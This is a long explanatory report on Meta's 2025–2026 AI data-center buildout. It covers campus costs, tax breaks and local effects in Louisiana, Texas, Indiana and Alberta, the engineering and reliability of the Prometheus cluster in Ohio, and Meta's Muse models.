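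Meta raised the campus's price to $27 billion in October 2025, when it announced the joint venture with Blue Owl. On 13 July 2026 it raised the price again, to more than $50 billion, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The campus would cover nearly 10 million square feet and have 5 GW of IT capacity. The phrase "IT capacity" suggests that the 5 GW excludes power for cooling, so the ten planned gas plants may not be oversized. However, a press release is weaker evidence than the records that opponents tried to subpoena.

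The July increase came with a much larger campus. The October increase is harder to explain, since Quartz (2026) gives the original design capacity as 2 GW. Richland Today's *Price tag nearly triples for Meta site* (2025) read the higher price as a hint that Meta was already planning to expand. Other hints came earlier, when Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the cluster could grow to 5 GW and Donald Trump told a cabinet meeting that August that the site would cost $50 billion. Meta declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Meta's planned Louisiana AI data center to cost $50 billion, Trump says* (2025).

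Meta had therefore probably planned the larger campus almost a year before it confirmed the cost. This timing gives some support to the many residents who feel that the biggest decisions were final before they understood the project's scale (Lake, 2026, *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*).

The $50 billion figure looks like a minimum. The earlier plan was $27 billion for 2 GW, or $13.5 billion per gigawatt. A $50 billion total leaves $23 billion for the other 3 GW, or about $7.7 billion per gigawatt. Some savings are plausible because the site already has roads and contractors, but at the earlier price the full 5 GW campus would cost about $68 billion.

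### What stands in Louisiana now

None of this capacity was operating in late November 2026, according to satellite-based estimates in Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*. Crews began clearing the land in December 2024 and had started the foundations by October 2025. On 19 September 2026, three of the nine buildings were complete and had nearly all their cooling equipment. Three more had finished or nearly finished roofs, two were at an earlier stage, and the ninth was only an outline on the ground.

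Electricity seems more likely than construction to determine the opening date. Epoch AI expects all nine buildings to be ready by the end of 2028, when Entergy plans to have two gas plants running beside the campus. Epoch projects 1,117 megawatts of IT power at that point and 2,064 megawatts a year later, after a third plant opens. Its early November ranking projected 1,632 megawatts for 2028, so the newer projection is lower for that year but higher for the site as a whole. If the dates hold, some finished buildings could wait about two years for full power, unless Entergy can supply part of it from the existing grid.

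Meta's own schedule is similar, with roughly 2 GW by 2030. Press reports say the full 5 GW campus will be finished around 2032. About 60% of its capacity would therefore come too late for Zuckerberg's goal of tens of gigawatts this decade.

### El Paso, Lebanon and Sturgeon County

Meta had been planning the Texas site since at least 2023. According to Data Center Map, in November 2023 a company called Wurldwide LLC was about to acquire some 1,040 acres from the city of El Paso for an unnamed user, and Meta's role became known a month later. Meta broke ground in October 2025 and announced an investment of more than $1.5 billion. In March 2026 it raised this to more than $10 billion and committed to one gigawatt of capacity.

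Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025) described from the start a site that could grow to a gigawatt, and Meta updated the post within hours to explain that the $1.5 billion covered only an initial phase. The later increase to $10 billion was therefore not a sevenfold cost overrun. The site should come online in 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026). That seems feasible for the early buildings. A satellite image from 6 May 2026 showed foundations for three buildings, with two rising and roof work started on one, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects.

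Meta's other American gigawatt campus is in Lebanon, Indiana, northwest of Indianapolis. Meta broke ground there on 11 February 2026. It expects the site to be operational at the end of 2027 or in early 2028, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026), though that date probably refers to the first buildings. Meta plans ten data center buildings in up to six phases, according to *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (2026), a release from the state's economic development agency, IEDC.

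Meta announced its first Canadian data center on 8 July 2026, in Sturgeon County, north of Edmonton. It would have a capacity of one gigawatt and cost more than C$13 billion, which CTV News converts to US$9.17 billion. The Government of Alberta lists construction through 2029 and a dedicated 932-megawatt gas plant around 2030. Until that plant opens, the campus can draw 250 megawatts from the existing gas plants of Alberta's Capital Power, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Big tech picks Alberta for its first Canadian data centre*, so it could run at only about a fifth of its planned size at first. Capital Power's contract lasts ten years, so the two supplies will eventually total 1,182 megawatts, about what a gigawatt of IT power plus cooling would need.

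The Alberta campus counts toward Meta's gigawatt goal but not its $600 billion US pledge. If every site stays on schedule, the four campuses will have about 5 GW by the end of 2030, or 6 GW with Prometheus. That is less than a third of 20 GW, the minimum implied by the goal of "tens of gigawatts". The rest would have to come from older data centers, rented capacity and sites Meta has not yet announced.

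### What $10 billion per gigawatt leaves out

Meta's announced prices are almost the same everywhere.

| Campus | Announced cost | Planned capacity | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | More than $50 billion | 5 GW | $10 billion |
| El Paso, Texas | More than $10 billion | 1 GW | $10 billion |
| Lebanon, Indiana | More than $10 billion | 1 GW | $10 billion |
| Sturgeon County, Alberta | About $9.2 billion | 1 GW | $9.2 billion |

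The Ohio cluster costs nearly four times as much. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects $38.7 billion for 1,022 megawatts, or $37.9 billion per gigawatt, including chips. Epoch AI's projection for Louisiana gives the same price per gigawatt, but this doesn't confirm the Ohio figure because both appear to come from the same cost model.

Chips explain most of the difference. The evidence is clearest for Alberta, where the C$13 billion excludes both the AI chips and the C$4.6 billion power plant that other companies are building, according to the Government of Alberta's *By the numbers*. For Louisiana, Deutscher's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the $50 billion leaves out the chips, and that processors and certain related items would bring the total to $250 billion. Meta has not published any figure beyond the $50 billion,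 according to Business Report's *Meta to spend an additional $40B to expand colossal Louisiana data center*. But when Meta announced the earlier price of $27 billion, it listed only buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment.

The evidence that the El Paso and Lebanon budgets exclude servers is indirect. IEDC describes the Indiana money as paying to "construct and outfit" the campus, which could include servers. But Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, which can't fit into a budget of about $10 billion. Epoch's estimate for everything else, $12 billion per gigawatt, is close to what Meta has announced at each of the four sites.

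Epoch AI's model, at $38 billion per gigawatt, would put the five-gigawatt Louisiana campus at $190 billion, $60 billion less than Bloomberg reported. The difference is entirely in the equipment, since Bloomberg's $200 billion for chips and related items comes to $40 billion per gigawatt. Bloomberg's sources may have assumed higher prices because Meta will buy most of these chips after 2028, or they may have counted items that Epoch AI leaves out. By either estimate, the campus would cost four to five times the announced sum.

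The announced costs of the three American campuses total $70 billion, or 12% of the $600 billion pledge. Including chips at Epoch AI's price, the campuses would cost about $266 billion, but much of that would be spent after 2028. If El Paso and Lebanon are both at full size by the end of 2028 and Louisiana has 1.1 GW, the capacity in place would have cost about $118 billion, a fifth of the pledge. Meta would also have spent some money on buildings still under construction, though Blue Owl is paying for part of the Louisiana campus.

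### Permanent jobs

Data centers take many people to build but few to run. The table divides each campus's cost by its expected permanent jobs, first using the announced cost and then including chips at $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Campus | Construction jobs at peak | Permanent jobs | Announced cost per permanent job | Cost per permanent job with chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 7,500 | About 1,000 | $50 million | $190 million |
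| El Paso | More than 4,000 | More than 300 | $33 million | $127 million |
| Lebanon | More than 4,000 | About 300 | $33 million | $127 million |
| Alberta | More than 3,000 | 300 | $31 million | $127 million |

Louisiana Economic Development said Meta's original $10 billion plan for the state would create more than 500 direct jobs, an investment of about $20 million per job. The investment has since grown fivefold, while the number of permanent jobs has only doubled. Most of the extra money is for equipment and larger halls, which don't need proportionally more staff.

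The job forecasts are believable because they are modest, at 200 to 300 people per gigawatt, but nobody can check them until the sites open. Meta and the states mostly say that a campus will "support" these jobs, a word that could cover contractors as well as Meta's own employees.

A thousand jobs would still matter a lot in Richland Parish, where that would be one for every 20 residents. Meta is giving Louisiana Delta Community College $5 million for training, and graduates of the parish's high schools can get full scholarships for data center trades, starting with the class of 2026. This improves the chance that local people get some of the permanent jobs. Residents have complained about Meta's reliance on out-of-state contractors during construction.

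Louisiana Economic Development also expects 1,900 indirect jobs, at suppliers, shops and other businesses. That is about two for each permanent job, nearly the same ratio as in its original forecast of 500 direct and 1,000 indirect jobs, so the agency probably applied a standard multiplier both times. Because the agency recruited the project, an independent estimate would be more convincing.

Some local businesses have done very well from the construction boom. Louisiana companies have received more than $1.6 billion in contracts since December 2024, according to Meta (2026). Scott Holmes's bus company, Mayo Tours, grew from 40 coaches to 102, and most of its drivers at the site earn over $80,000 a year in a region with a median income of $42,000. A coffee business called HeBrews grew from 40 customers on a good day to more than 130. Meta chose these examples for its own announcement, and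 they depend on thousands of builders. The permanent staff of 1,000 will be too small to fill Mayo Tours' 102 coaches.

### Tax breaks in Louisiana, Indiana and Alberta

To get the campus, Louisiana exempted data centers built before 2029 from sales tax for 20 years, under a law that Governor Jeff Landry signed in late 2024. The exemption covers servers, chillers and electrical equipment, which make up most of Meta's spending there. Sherwood News estimated the benefit to Meta at $3.3 billion, according to TechRadar's *Meta to receive over $3 billion in tax breaks*. That would be $3.3 million for each of the 1,000 permanent jobs.

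The estimate dates from when the campus was expected to cost $10 billion, and it's probably too low for the enlarged one. No ordinary sales tax would take a third of $10 billion, so Sherwood must have included chips that weren't part of that figure. Servers and networking for 5 GW would cost about $130 billion at Epoch AI's price. If the exemption covers all of it, each percentage point of tax that the state and parish waive would save Meta $1.3 billion. Meta would also replace most of the servers about three times in 20 years and save tax on each new set.

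The tax exemption is a real loss to Louisiana only if Meta would have come without it. Susan Bourgeois, the state's economic development secretary, told the Times-Picayune that Meta's position was "If you don't have this, we will not consider your state." Mike Busada, a lawyer who helped negotiate the deals, said the state did not want to give "a dollar more than we have to". If they are right, Louisiana lost no revenue, because it would have had no data center to tax. Both were defending a deal they had worked on, but their argument is plausible because other states offer similar exemptions.

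Indiana's exemption can last even longer. It starts at 35 years for an investment of at least $1 billion and grows in five-year steps to a maximum of 50. Under IEDC's terms, Meta would reach the maximum with $6.4 billion of eligible spending, less than two thirds of the announced cost, and could avoid sales tax into the 2070s. In return, Meta promised the city of Lebanon $1.5 million a year for each completed phase, or $9 million a year if it builds all six.

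Alberta, by contrast, offers no subsidies and charges large data centers a levy of up to 2% of the value of their computing equipment, according to the Government of Alberta's *Alberta's AI data centres*. At the full rate, the levy on a gigawatt's worth of servers and networking would be about US$520 million. Meta chose Alberta anyway, which weakens the claim that it needs a tax break to build, though the province had other attractions, such as plentiful gas. Louisiana was also competing with states that had exemptions, so it could have lost the project by refusing to offer one.

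The province expects the campus to bring about C$250 million a year in public benefits, including royalties, taxes, levies and fees (Government of Alberta, *Meta makes historic investment in Alberta*, 2026). The royalties presumably depend on how much Alberta gas the power plant burns.

### Schools, rents and roads

Meta still pays a 1% local sales tax on its purchases in Richland Parish, and a local ordinance directs the money to bonuses for school employees. Sheldon Jones, the school superintendent, said teachers received $10,000 last year and over $50,000 this year. The average teacher's salary in Louisiana is $56,785, among the lowest in the country. Jones also said that every teacher the district interviewed this year was fully certified, for the first time in his 30-year career.

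The bonuses may not last. Scott Franklin, a director of the parish's chamber of commerce, told the Wall Street Journal that sales tax at this level "may be somewhat temporary", since most of it comes from construction. But if the 1% tax also applies to chips, the largest taxable purchases are still to come, and equipping the first 2 GW would bring in about $520 million, or $26,000 for every resident. Lake reports that Meta pays the 1% on its purchases, while TechRadar reports that it pays no sales tax on GPUs.

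Rents are the most serious local problem. At its peak, the site would have 7,500 construction workers in a parish of 20,000 people, which was bound to increase demand for housing. In spring 2026, Sharon Goldman of Fortune reported rising rents, heavier traffic and attempted evictions in the area. Erika James, a mother of two who grew up in the parish, now lives in a mobile home park in Monroe, about 30 minutes from the site. She told Goldman that her family might have to leave the area altogether, because "there is nowhere to go if you can't pay triple prices".

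Her account suggests that the pressure on rents extends well beyond the parish, though it doesn't measure the average increase. Some of that pressure should ease when the builders leave, but families who have moved away by then may not come back.

Traffic is slower and car crashes are increasing, according to Moneywise's *Some Louisiana teachers are getting $50,000 bonuses*. Meta has promised more than $1 billion for roads, water and wastewater systems, up from $200 million in the original plan. That is about $50,000 per resident and should give the parish much better roads, though they may not be finished until most of the construction trucks have gone. The money won't lower rents, and the higher wages and bonuses may make housing harder to find for people like James, who compete with neighbours and newcomers earning far more than before.

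## Prometheus: building and running the first gigawatt-scale cluster, 2025 to October 2026

Meta trained its 2026 models in New Albany, Ohio, while its Louisiana campus and other new campuses were still under construction. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the New Albany site was serving ordinary web traffic two years earlier. By October 2026, it held hundreds of thousands of GPUs working as one cluster. Meta had finished the first phase and used it to train its new Muse models, including the most advanced, Muse Wonder.

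### Leased buildings and tents

A conventional Meta site has only a small fraction of a gigawatt of capacity, so Meta combined several of its own buildings in New Albany with tents and neighboring colocation facilities, where companies rent out data center space, power and cooling. Epoch AI lists 27 existing or planned buildings along the full length of the town's business park. Eighteen are tents, and at least four belong to the colocation companies QTS and Vantage.

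The tents are long rectangular halls of waterproof, puncture-resistant fabric over an aluminium frame (Data Centre Magazine, 2026). Meta calls them "rapid deployment structures". They take three months to build, according to *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026). Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that Meta's first five buildings in New Albany took two to three years, and estimates that the tents halved the time needed to add computing capacity.

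Satellite images suggest that the structures went up quickly, well before their power supply was ready. Crews began clearing the ground for five tents at the northern end in June 2025. One had a roof by mid-October, and all five had roofs by mid-January 2026. The tents depend on an adjacent gas plant, which Epoch AI expected to be fully running only around the end of November 2026, more than 13 months after the first roof was in place.

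That makes about 18 months from bare ground to a working tent, so Meta saved 6 to 18 months compared with its usual buildings. (Cleanview dates the start of five tents to April to June 2026. This is probably a slip for 2025, given what the satellites had already photographed by January.)

Tents also contributed less to the early cluster than their fame suggests. Dan Rabinovitsj, a Meta vice president, told a conference in October 2025 that Prometheus was up and running, and Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025) describes it as built in tents. Epoch AI's timeline shows only 76 megawatts operating that week, in buildings it doesn't label as tents, and dates the first working tents to the summer of 2026. Epoch AI may have missed a small early tent, but permanent buildings seem to have accounted for nearly all of the cluster's power until that summer.

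### Power without diesel backup

Meta also saved time by leaving out backup diesel generators, which is unusual for a site of this size. The tents have none and use prefabricated power and cooling modules, according to Data Centre Magazine. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* explains that most large data centers meet a reliability standard that always requires backup power for the computing equipment.

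Giving this up is sensible for training. When a training hall loses power, the job stops and engineers restart it from the last saved copy, whereas users notice at once if a data center that handles messages or ads loses power. A tent that lost power for ten hours a year would be unavailable about 0.1% of the time. An outage in one tent also interrupts any job that spans several halls, but only until engineers restart the job without that tent. The tents would be poorly suited to services that Meta's users depend on, unless another site could take over immediately.

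Epoch AI's timeline includes three on-site gas plants, which make the power supply more fragile in one respect. The 200-megawatt plant that Williams began building in June 2025 has no link to the regional grid, so its only backup is its own spare turbines and batteries.

An isolated plant also has to follow sudden changes in demand. In synchronized training, thousands of GPUs calculate and pause together. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) reports that this made power draw swing by tens of megawatts at the site where Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. A large grid can absorb such swings easily, but they are a big share of a 200-megawatt plant's output. By March 2026, satellite images showed batteries beside the southern plant. These can probably smooth out the swings and cover short failures.

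The equipment inside each tent is worth far more than the tent itself. Based on Epoch AI's figures, each tent has about 26 megawatts of IT power. At 140 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs, with an allowance for storage and networking, that is enough for roughly 11,600 GPUs. They would cost about $700 million at $60,000 per chip, the price Cleanview gives. A cheap structure saves very little by comparison, so Meta must have used tents for speed.

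### How 72 GPUs work as one accelerator

Most of the GPUs in Prometheus work in groups of 72 that behave like a single, much larger chip, because a large model doesn't fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A Blackwell GPU has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so the model alone would fill eleven of them, and training needs several times as much space for intermediate results. GPUs that share a model also exchange data constantly. Within a group, they do this over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, which is much faster than the network between groups.

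Meta (2024) presented its version of this system, Catalina, to the Open Compute Project, an organisation through which companies share hardware designs. Nvidia's standard design puts all 72 GPUs in one rack, but Meta's engineers spread them over two and ran NVLink cables between the racks. *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)* (Arnold and Bowman, 2025) lists the differences.

| | Nvidia's standard design | Meta's Catalina |
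|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 |
| Memory attached to the GPUs | 13.4 terabytes | 13.4 terabytes |
| CPUs | 36 | 72 |
| Memory attached to the CPUs | 17.3 terabytes | 34.6 terabytes |
| Racks of computing equipment | 1 | 2 |

The computing power is the same, but each GPU has its own CPU and twice as much CPU memory. CPUs load and prepare the training data, and in reinforcement learning they often run the programs in which a model attempts its tasks. The arrangement also leaves room for more networking. Each GPU has two 400-gigabit-per-second connections, and Lee and colleagues write that this let Meta offer 800 gigabits per second per GPU earlier than the rest of the industry.

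Splitting the group means Meta needs twice as many racks for the same number of GPUs, but data centers usually run out of power before they run out of floor space. The split also lowers the load to about 70 kilowatts per rack, well below the 93.5-kilowatt limit that Arnold and Bowman give for Meta's design.

Prometheus already contains two generations of Nvidia systems, and a third, Vera Rubin, is due soon. In a synchronized job that spans generations, the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones at every step. Meta will probably keep most large jobs within one generation, so the whole cluster may rarely work on a single model.

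### Cooling old and new buildings

Liquid removes heat from such dense racks much more easily than air does. If the coolant warms by 10°C, removing 140 kilowatts of heat from two racks takes about 3.3 litres of water a second, or about 11,600 litres of air, which would have to blow through the racks at high speed. Pumps can push the water through narrow pipes to metal plates that sit directly on the chips.

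Meta's older halls have no pipes for liquid cooling, so the liquid flows from the chips to the four cooling racks beside them, where fans cool it with air, as in a car radiator. The building's normal air cooling then removes the heat. In a building with its own liquid cooling, Meta can leave out those four racks, and the same floor could hold up to three times as many GPUs if there were enough power.

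The newer system circulates a mixture of water and glycol in a closed loop and reuses it for up to a decade, according to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). The liquid doesn't evaporate, so the loop needs little new water once full.

Liquid cooling introduces the risk of a leak, which can ruin equipment worth millions of dollars. Catalina has leak sensors on the chips' cooling plates, in the trays that hold the chips, in the racks and on the floor. A controller in each rack alerts staff to small leaks and, for serious ones, cuts the power and shuts off the liquid. A shutdown protects the hardware but can interrupt a training job, so engineers have to set the thresholds carefully.

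### Two ways to avoid traffic jams

The network has to connect the 72-GPU groups so that none of them waits long for data. Training traffic is harder to spread out than ordinary internet traffic because it comes in bursts from thousands of GPUs at once, rather than from millions of users acting independently. If too many packets (small pieces of data) go to the same switch, they queue there, and the whole job has to wait for the last one.

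Meta uses two network designs for this. In one, the Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF), a switch sorts waiting packets into separate queues by destination. It sends packets only when the receiving side has room, and spreads them evenly over all available links. Meta (2024) says this avoids congestion instead of reacting to it. "Disaggregated" means that Meta builds the network from separate switches, which it can buy from several suppliers, and runs its own software on them.

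Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) announced a larger, two-stage version of DSF that connects up to 18,432 GPUs, in 256 groups of 72. The network is non-blocking, so all the GPUs can send at full speed at once, provided they don't all send to the same place. Each GPU sends 800 gigabits a second, for a total of about 14.7 million gigabits (14.7 petabits) a second. By the power figure above, the 256 groups would draw about 36 megawatts, roughly what one of Meta's older buildings can supply, so a DSF network covers about one building.

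In the Non-Scheduled Fabric (NSF), by contrast, GPUs send packets immediately, without waiting for permission, and each switch directs them along whichever path is least busy. The switches have shallow buffers, meaning little memory for waiting packets. This limits how long packets can spend in a queue, but it also leaves little room for routing errors. Meta designed NSF for its largest clusters and named Prometheus as an example.

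IEEE ComSoc's *OCP 2025 Meta keynote* (2025) says NSF suits "the most latency-sensitive AI workloads". Scheduling slightly delays every message, and the delay grows with distance because the request and the permission both have to travel. The delay hardly matters in a small network, where the even traffic is worth it, but NSF's immediate start is more attractive across a very large cluster. This is a plausible reason for having both designs, but Meta's announcement includes no measurements comparing them, so it's hard to say how large either one's advantage is.

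### Connecting buildings and distant regions

Another layer, which Meta calls backend aggregation, joins the networks of separate buildings. It links both DSF and NSF buildings, so Meta doesn't have to rebuild the older ones. Links between buildings are expensive, and Meta provides fewer of them than the GPUs could fill. The usual ratio is about 4.5 to 1, so if all the GPUs in a building sent data to other buildings at once, each would get about 178 of its 800 gigabits a second.

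The new GPUs can send data to other buildings at 22% of the speed they reach within their own, compared with about 36% in the cluster that Meta made from five buildings. They can still send more in absolute terms, because each H100 in that cluster had a connection of only 400 gigabits and could send about 143 gigabits to other buildings. But the new GPUs also calculate faster and so produce more data to exchange. Meta's engineers have to divide each job so that the GPUs that communicate most are in the same building.

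Meta reports a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, which are separate groups of buildings. An 18,432-GPU building can send out about 3.3 petabits per second at the usual ratio, so the connection between two regions can carry the full output of 5 to 15 such buildings at once. At 16 petabits per second, sending the 2-terabyte, trillion-parameter model above would take one millisecond.

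The speed of light also limits how quickly distant sites can communicate. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Rabinovitsj said Meta planned clusters across regions hundreds of kilometres apart. A round trip between two sites 300 kilometres apart takes 3 milliseconds, however much capacity Meta adds, compared with 3 microseconds between two buildings 300 metres apart.

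Distance also explains why the switches between regions have deep buffers. When a switch's buffer is nearly full, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving until the signal reaches the sender and the packets already in transit come in. On an 800-gigabit link, that is about half a megabyte over 500 metres and about 100 megabytes over 100 kilometres, and the switch loses whatever it can't store. Meta therefore keeps its shallow-buffer switches inside the buildings and puts deep-buffer ones on the long routes.

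Distance also makes routing harder. According to slides from Meta (2025), limited power at each site often forces the company to spread GPUs over large distances, which leaves many packets in transit and arriving out of order. Meta is also adapting the software that assigns jobs to machines to manage training across distant sites. Such training should work best for jobs that need little synchronization, such as much of reinforcement learning. A job that synchronizes many times a second would lose a lot of time over 300 kilometres, however good the switches are.

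### Interruptions and goodput

Failures often interrupt large training runs. Engineers measure the effect with goodput, the share of a job's time spent on useful work. The rest goes to saving copies of the model, finding faults, restarting, and repeating lost work. Meta achieved more than 85% goodput in Muse Wonder's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and more than 90% in reinforcement learning.

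Lee and colleagues also report an average of about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so a job on 100,000 GPUs stops about every 28 minutes. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, or about 32 minutes for a job of that size.

Surprisingly, this is hardly better than Meta managed with Llama 3. That run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected failures over 54 days, about half of them caused by the GPUs or their memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. That is one unexpected failure every 50,700 GPU-hours. Vashishtha gives 466 interruptions in total, including planned ones, or one every 45,600 GPU-hours. Muse Wonder's figure of 47,000 lies between the two.

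The comparison makes Prometheus look slightly worse than it is. Each of its GPUs does roughly two and a half times as much calculation as an H100, so Meta gets more than twice as much work done between interruptions. The newer systems also have more parts that can fail, including the liquid cooling and the cables between racks. Still, the number of GPUs in a job has grown much faster than the reliability of each one, so the job stops more often.

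To limit the work lost in a failure, engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of everything a job needs to continue, above all the model's current parameters. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine, load the latest checkpoint and carry on. On average, a failure destroys half the work done between two checkpoints. Vashishtha gives the example of a job that fails every three hours and saves every 30 minutes. Each failure destroys an average of 15 minutes of work, and finding the fault and restarting takes about 15 more, so the job loses about a sixth of its time.

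On 100,000 GPUs the same routine would be disastrous, because half an hour of losses would follow every 28 minutes of running. Saving more often reduces the lost work, but each save also takes time. A standard formula gives the best compromise:

interval between checkpoints = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

In an illustrative case where each save pauses the job for 10 seconds and failures come every 28 minutes, the best interval between saves is about three minutes. Saving then takes about 5% of the time, and redoing lost work takes another 5%. If each restart takes one minute, restarts use a further 3.5%, and goodput is about 86%. With five-minute restarts, goodput would fall to about 72%.

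Larger jobs make this much harder. The table uses Meta's improved figure of 54,000 GPU-hours, and its last column includes the time spent saving.

| GPUs in one job | Average time between stops | Time that can be lost per stop at 85% goodput |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 100,000 | 32 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes 14 seconds | 29 seconds |

Meta's engineers write that at full scale Prometheus will have about a million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep". At today's reliability, a single job of that size would have to recover from each failure in less than half a minute. To keep the 32-minute interval between failures, Meta would have to raise the average tenfold, to 540,000 GPU-hours per failure. It will more likely run several jobs at once or design its software so that most of the cluster can continue when one group of GPUs fails.

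Reinforcement learning already works a little like this, which probably explains its higher goodput. Many copies of the model attempt tasks independently, so if one fails, the others can keep going.

Meta also uses a system it calls "server karma" to predict which servers are likely to fail, so that staff can take them offline first. Firmware fixes are slow to take effect. Vashishtha, who manages firmware releases for a large fleet of AI machines, describes testing each one for several days and then installing it region by region over two weeks. One update that lowered the chips' power limit made training steps 5% slower, and only a test of the full system caught the slowdown. Meta faces the same problem with at least two generations of hardware in one cluster.

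### Epoch AI's estimate of the size

The first phase of Prometheus is much smaller than the "gigawatt-scale" cluster Lee and colleagues describe. In its 2 October 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that 471 megawatts of IT power were in operation, with computing capacity equal to 536,000 H100s and a cost of $17.8 billion.

| Date | Change since the previous row | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost |
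|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First buildings running | 76 MW | 87,000 | $2.9 billion |
| January 2026 | Six buildings running | 368 MW | 419,000 | $13.9 billion |
| August 2026 | Four tents added | 471 MW | 536,000 | $17.8 billion |
| November 2026 (projected) | Eight more tents | 676 MW | 770,000 | $25.6 billion |
| July 2027 (projected) | Three Vantage buildings | 868 MW | 989,000 | $32.9 billion |
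| July 2028 (projected) | Last six tents | 1,022 MW | 1,164,000 | $38.7 billion |

Epoch AI's analysts first work out which buildings are running by checking satellite images for finished roofs, cooling equipment, paved ground and cars in the car park. An infrared drone video from 31 August gave them better evidence for the tents. It showed heat from the roof vents of only four of the six tents in the southern group. About 69% of the adjacent power plant's capacity was running, which is consistent with four of the six tents being in use. The analysts then estimate each building's power from its cooling equipment and from regulatory filings, and convert power into computing capacity using the specifications of Nvidia's B300 chip.

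Each step in the estimate adds some error. Epoch AI doesn't know what type of cooling the site uses, so a model based on cooling equipment is less dependable. Epoch AI also assumes the same chip everywhere, although Meta has installed two generations and plans to add Vera Rubin. Newer chips usually do more computation per watt, so the later computing figures are probably too low. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site's IT power in the summer was probably between 336 and 659 megawatts. For Prometheus to have reached a gigawatt of IT power already, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than two.

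A supply of 471 megawatts would support about 210,000 GPUs, assuming 140 kilowatts for each group of 72 and the usual allowance for other computing equipment. That is consistent with Meta's own description of "hundreds of thousands", though at the low end.

The planned million GPUs are harder to reconcile with one gigawatt, because by the same arithmetic they would need about 2.2 gigawatts of IT power. Meta may intend to expand Prometheus well beyond Epoch AI's list of buildings, or it may be including GPUs at other sites, since the engineers call the GPUs "distributed". Meta may also be counting each of the two large pieces of silicon in a Blackwell GPU separately, which would give about 920,000 at 1,022 megawatts. But the same article counts 72 GPUs to a group, which is the ordinary count of one GPU per package.

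### Cost per gigawatt

Dividing $17.8 billion by 0.471 gigawatts gives $37.8 billion per gigawatt, almost the same as for the full site in 2028. Both figures come from Epoch AI's cost model, so they don't show what Meta paid. Tents without diesel generators should cost less than the permanent buildings in the model, though Meta may have paid more for equipment and labour because it was in a rush.

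Cleanview's figure of $60,000 per GPU looks about right. Servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's cost model, or about $12.2 billion for the part of Prometheus that is running. Spread over 210,000 GPUs, that is $58,000 each.

Meta's capital expenditure on the first phase was probably somewhat below the $17.8 billion total, even if Epoch AI's price is exactly right. Landlords paid for the leased buildings, and other companies can own the power plants. Meta bears those costs gradually, through rent and electricity bills.

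### A gigawatt in 2026?

When Zuckerberg announced Prometheus in July 2025, press coverage treated it as a race. Wccftech's *Meta Is Building the World's Largest AI Cluster* predicted that the first gigawatt-scale cluster would go live by 2026 and beat OpenAI's Stargate. The January 2026 issue of Data Centre Magazine still predicted that the site would draw more than a gigawatt that year.

Meta did not win that race. Amazon's New Carlisle site had an estimated 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, 2.2 times the October estimate for Prometheus. Even allowing for large errors in both estimates, the Amazon site is very probably larger. If Meta got its eight additional tents running by the end of November, the ratio fell to about 1.5. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, has nearly twice the computing capacity of Prometheus.

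Zuckerberg had said that Prometheus would be a one-gigawatt cluster and would start up in 2026. It did start up, arguably a few months early, and it has trained the models Meta wanted it for. If he meant that it would reach a full gigawatt in 2026, Meta will miss that target. Epoch AI projects 676 megawatts of IT power at the end of November, which is equivalent to about 810 to 950 megawatts for the whole site, including cooling. Prometheus would pass a gigawatt of whole-site power between January and July 2027, and a gigawatt of IT power in mid-2028.

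Electricity is the main reason for the later date. The last six tents, with room for about 70,000 GPUs, already looked complete in August 2026, but the gas plant meant to supply them isn't due until the third quarter of 2028. Epoch AI calls its date conservative, and Meta could run the tents sooner by finding power elsewhere.

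## What the compute has produced, and the plan to rent out the surplus, 2026

### The Muse models

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Muse Spark placed in the top five on the benchmarks of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. By July the lab had also released an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, and models that generate images and video. On 12 October it released Muse Wonder, which Meta trained on Prometheus.

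Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and the independent scores don't support that description. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 at its maximum effort setting. The score of 44 doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, which Meta introduced the same day, so Meta's best model may be closer to the top. Meta also claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools.

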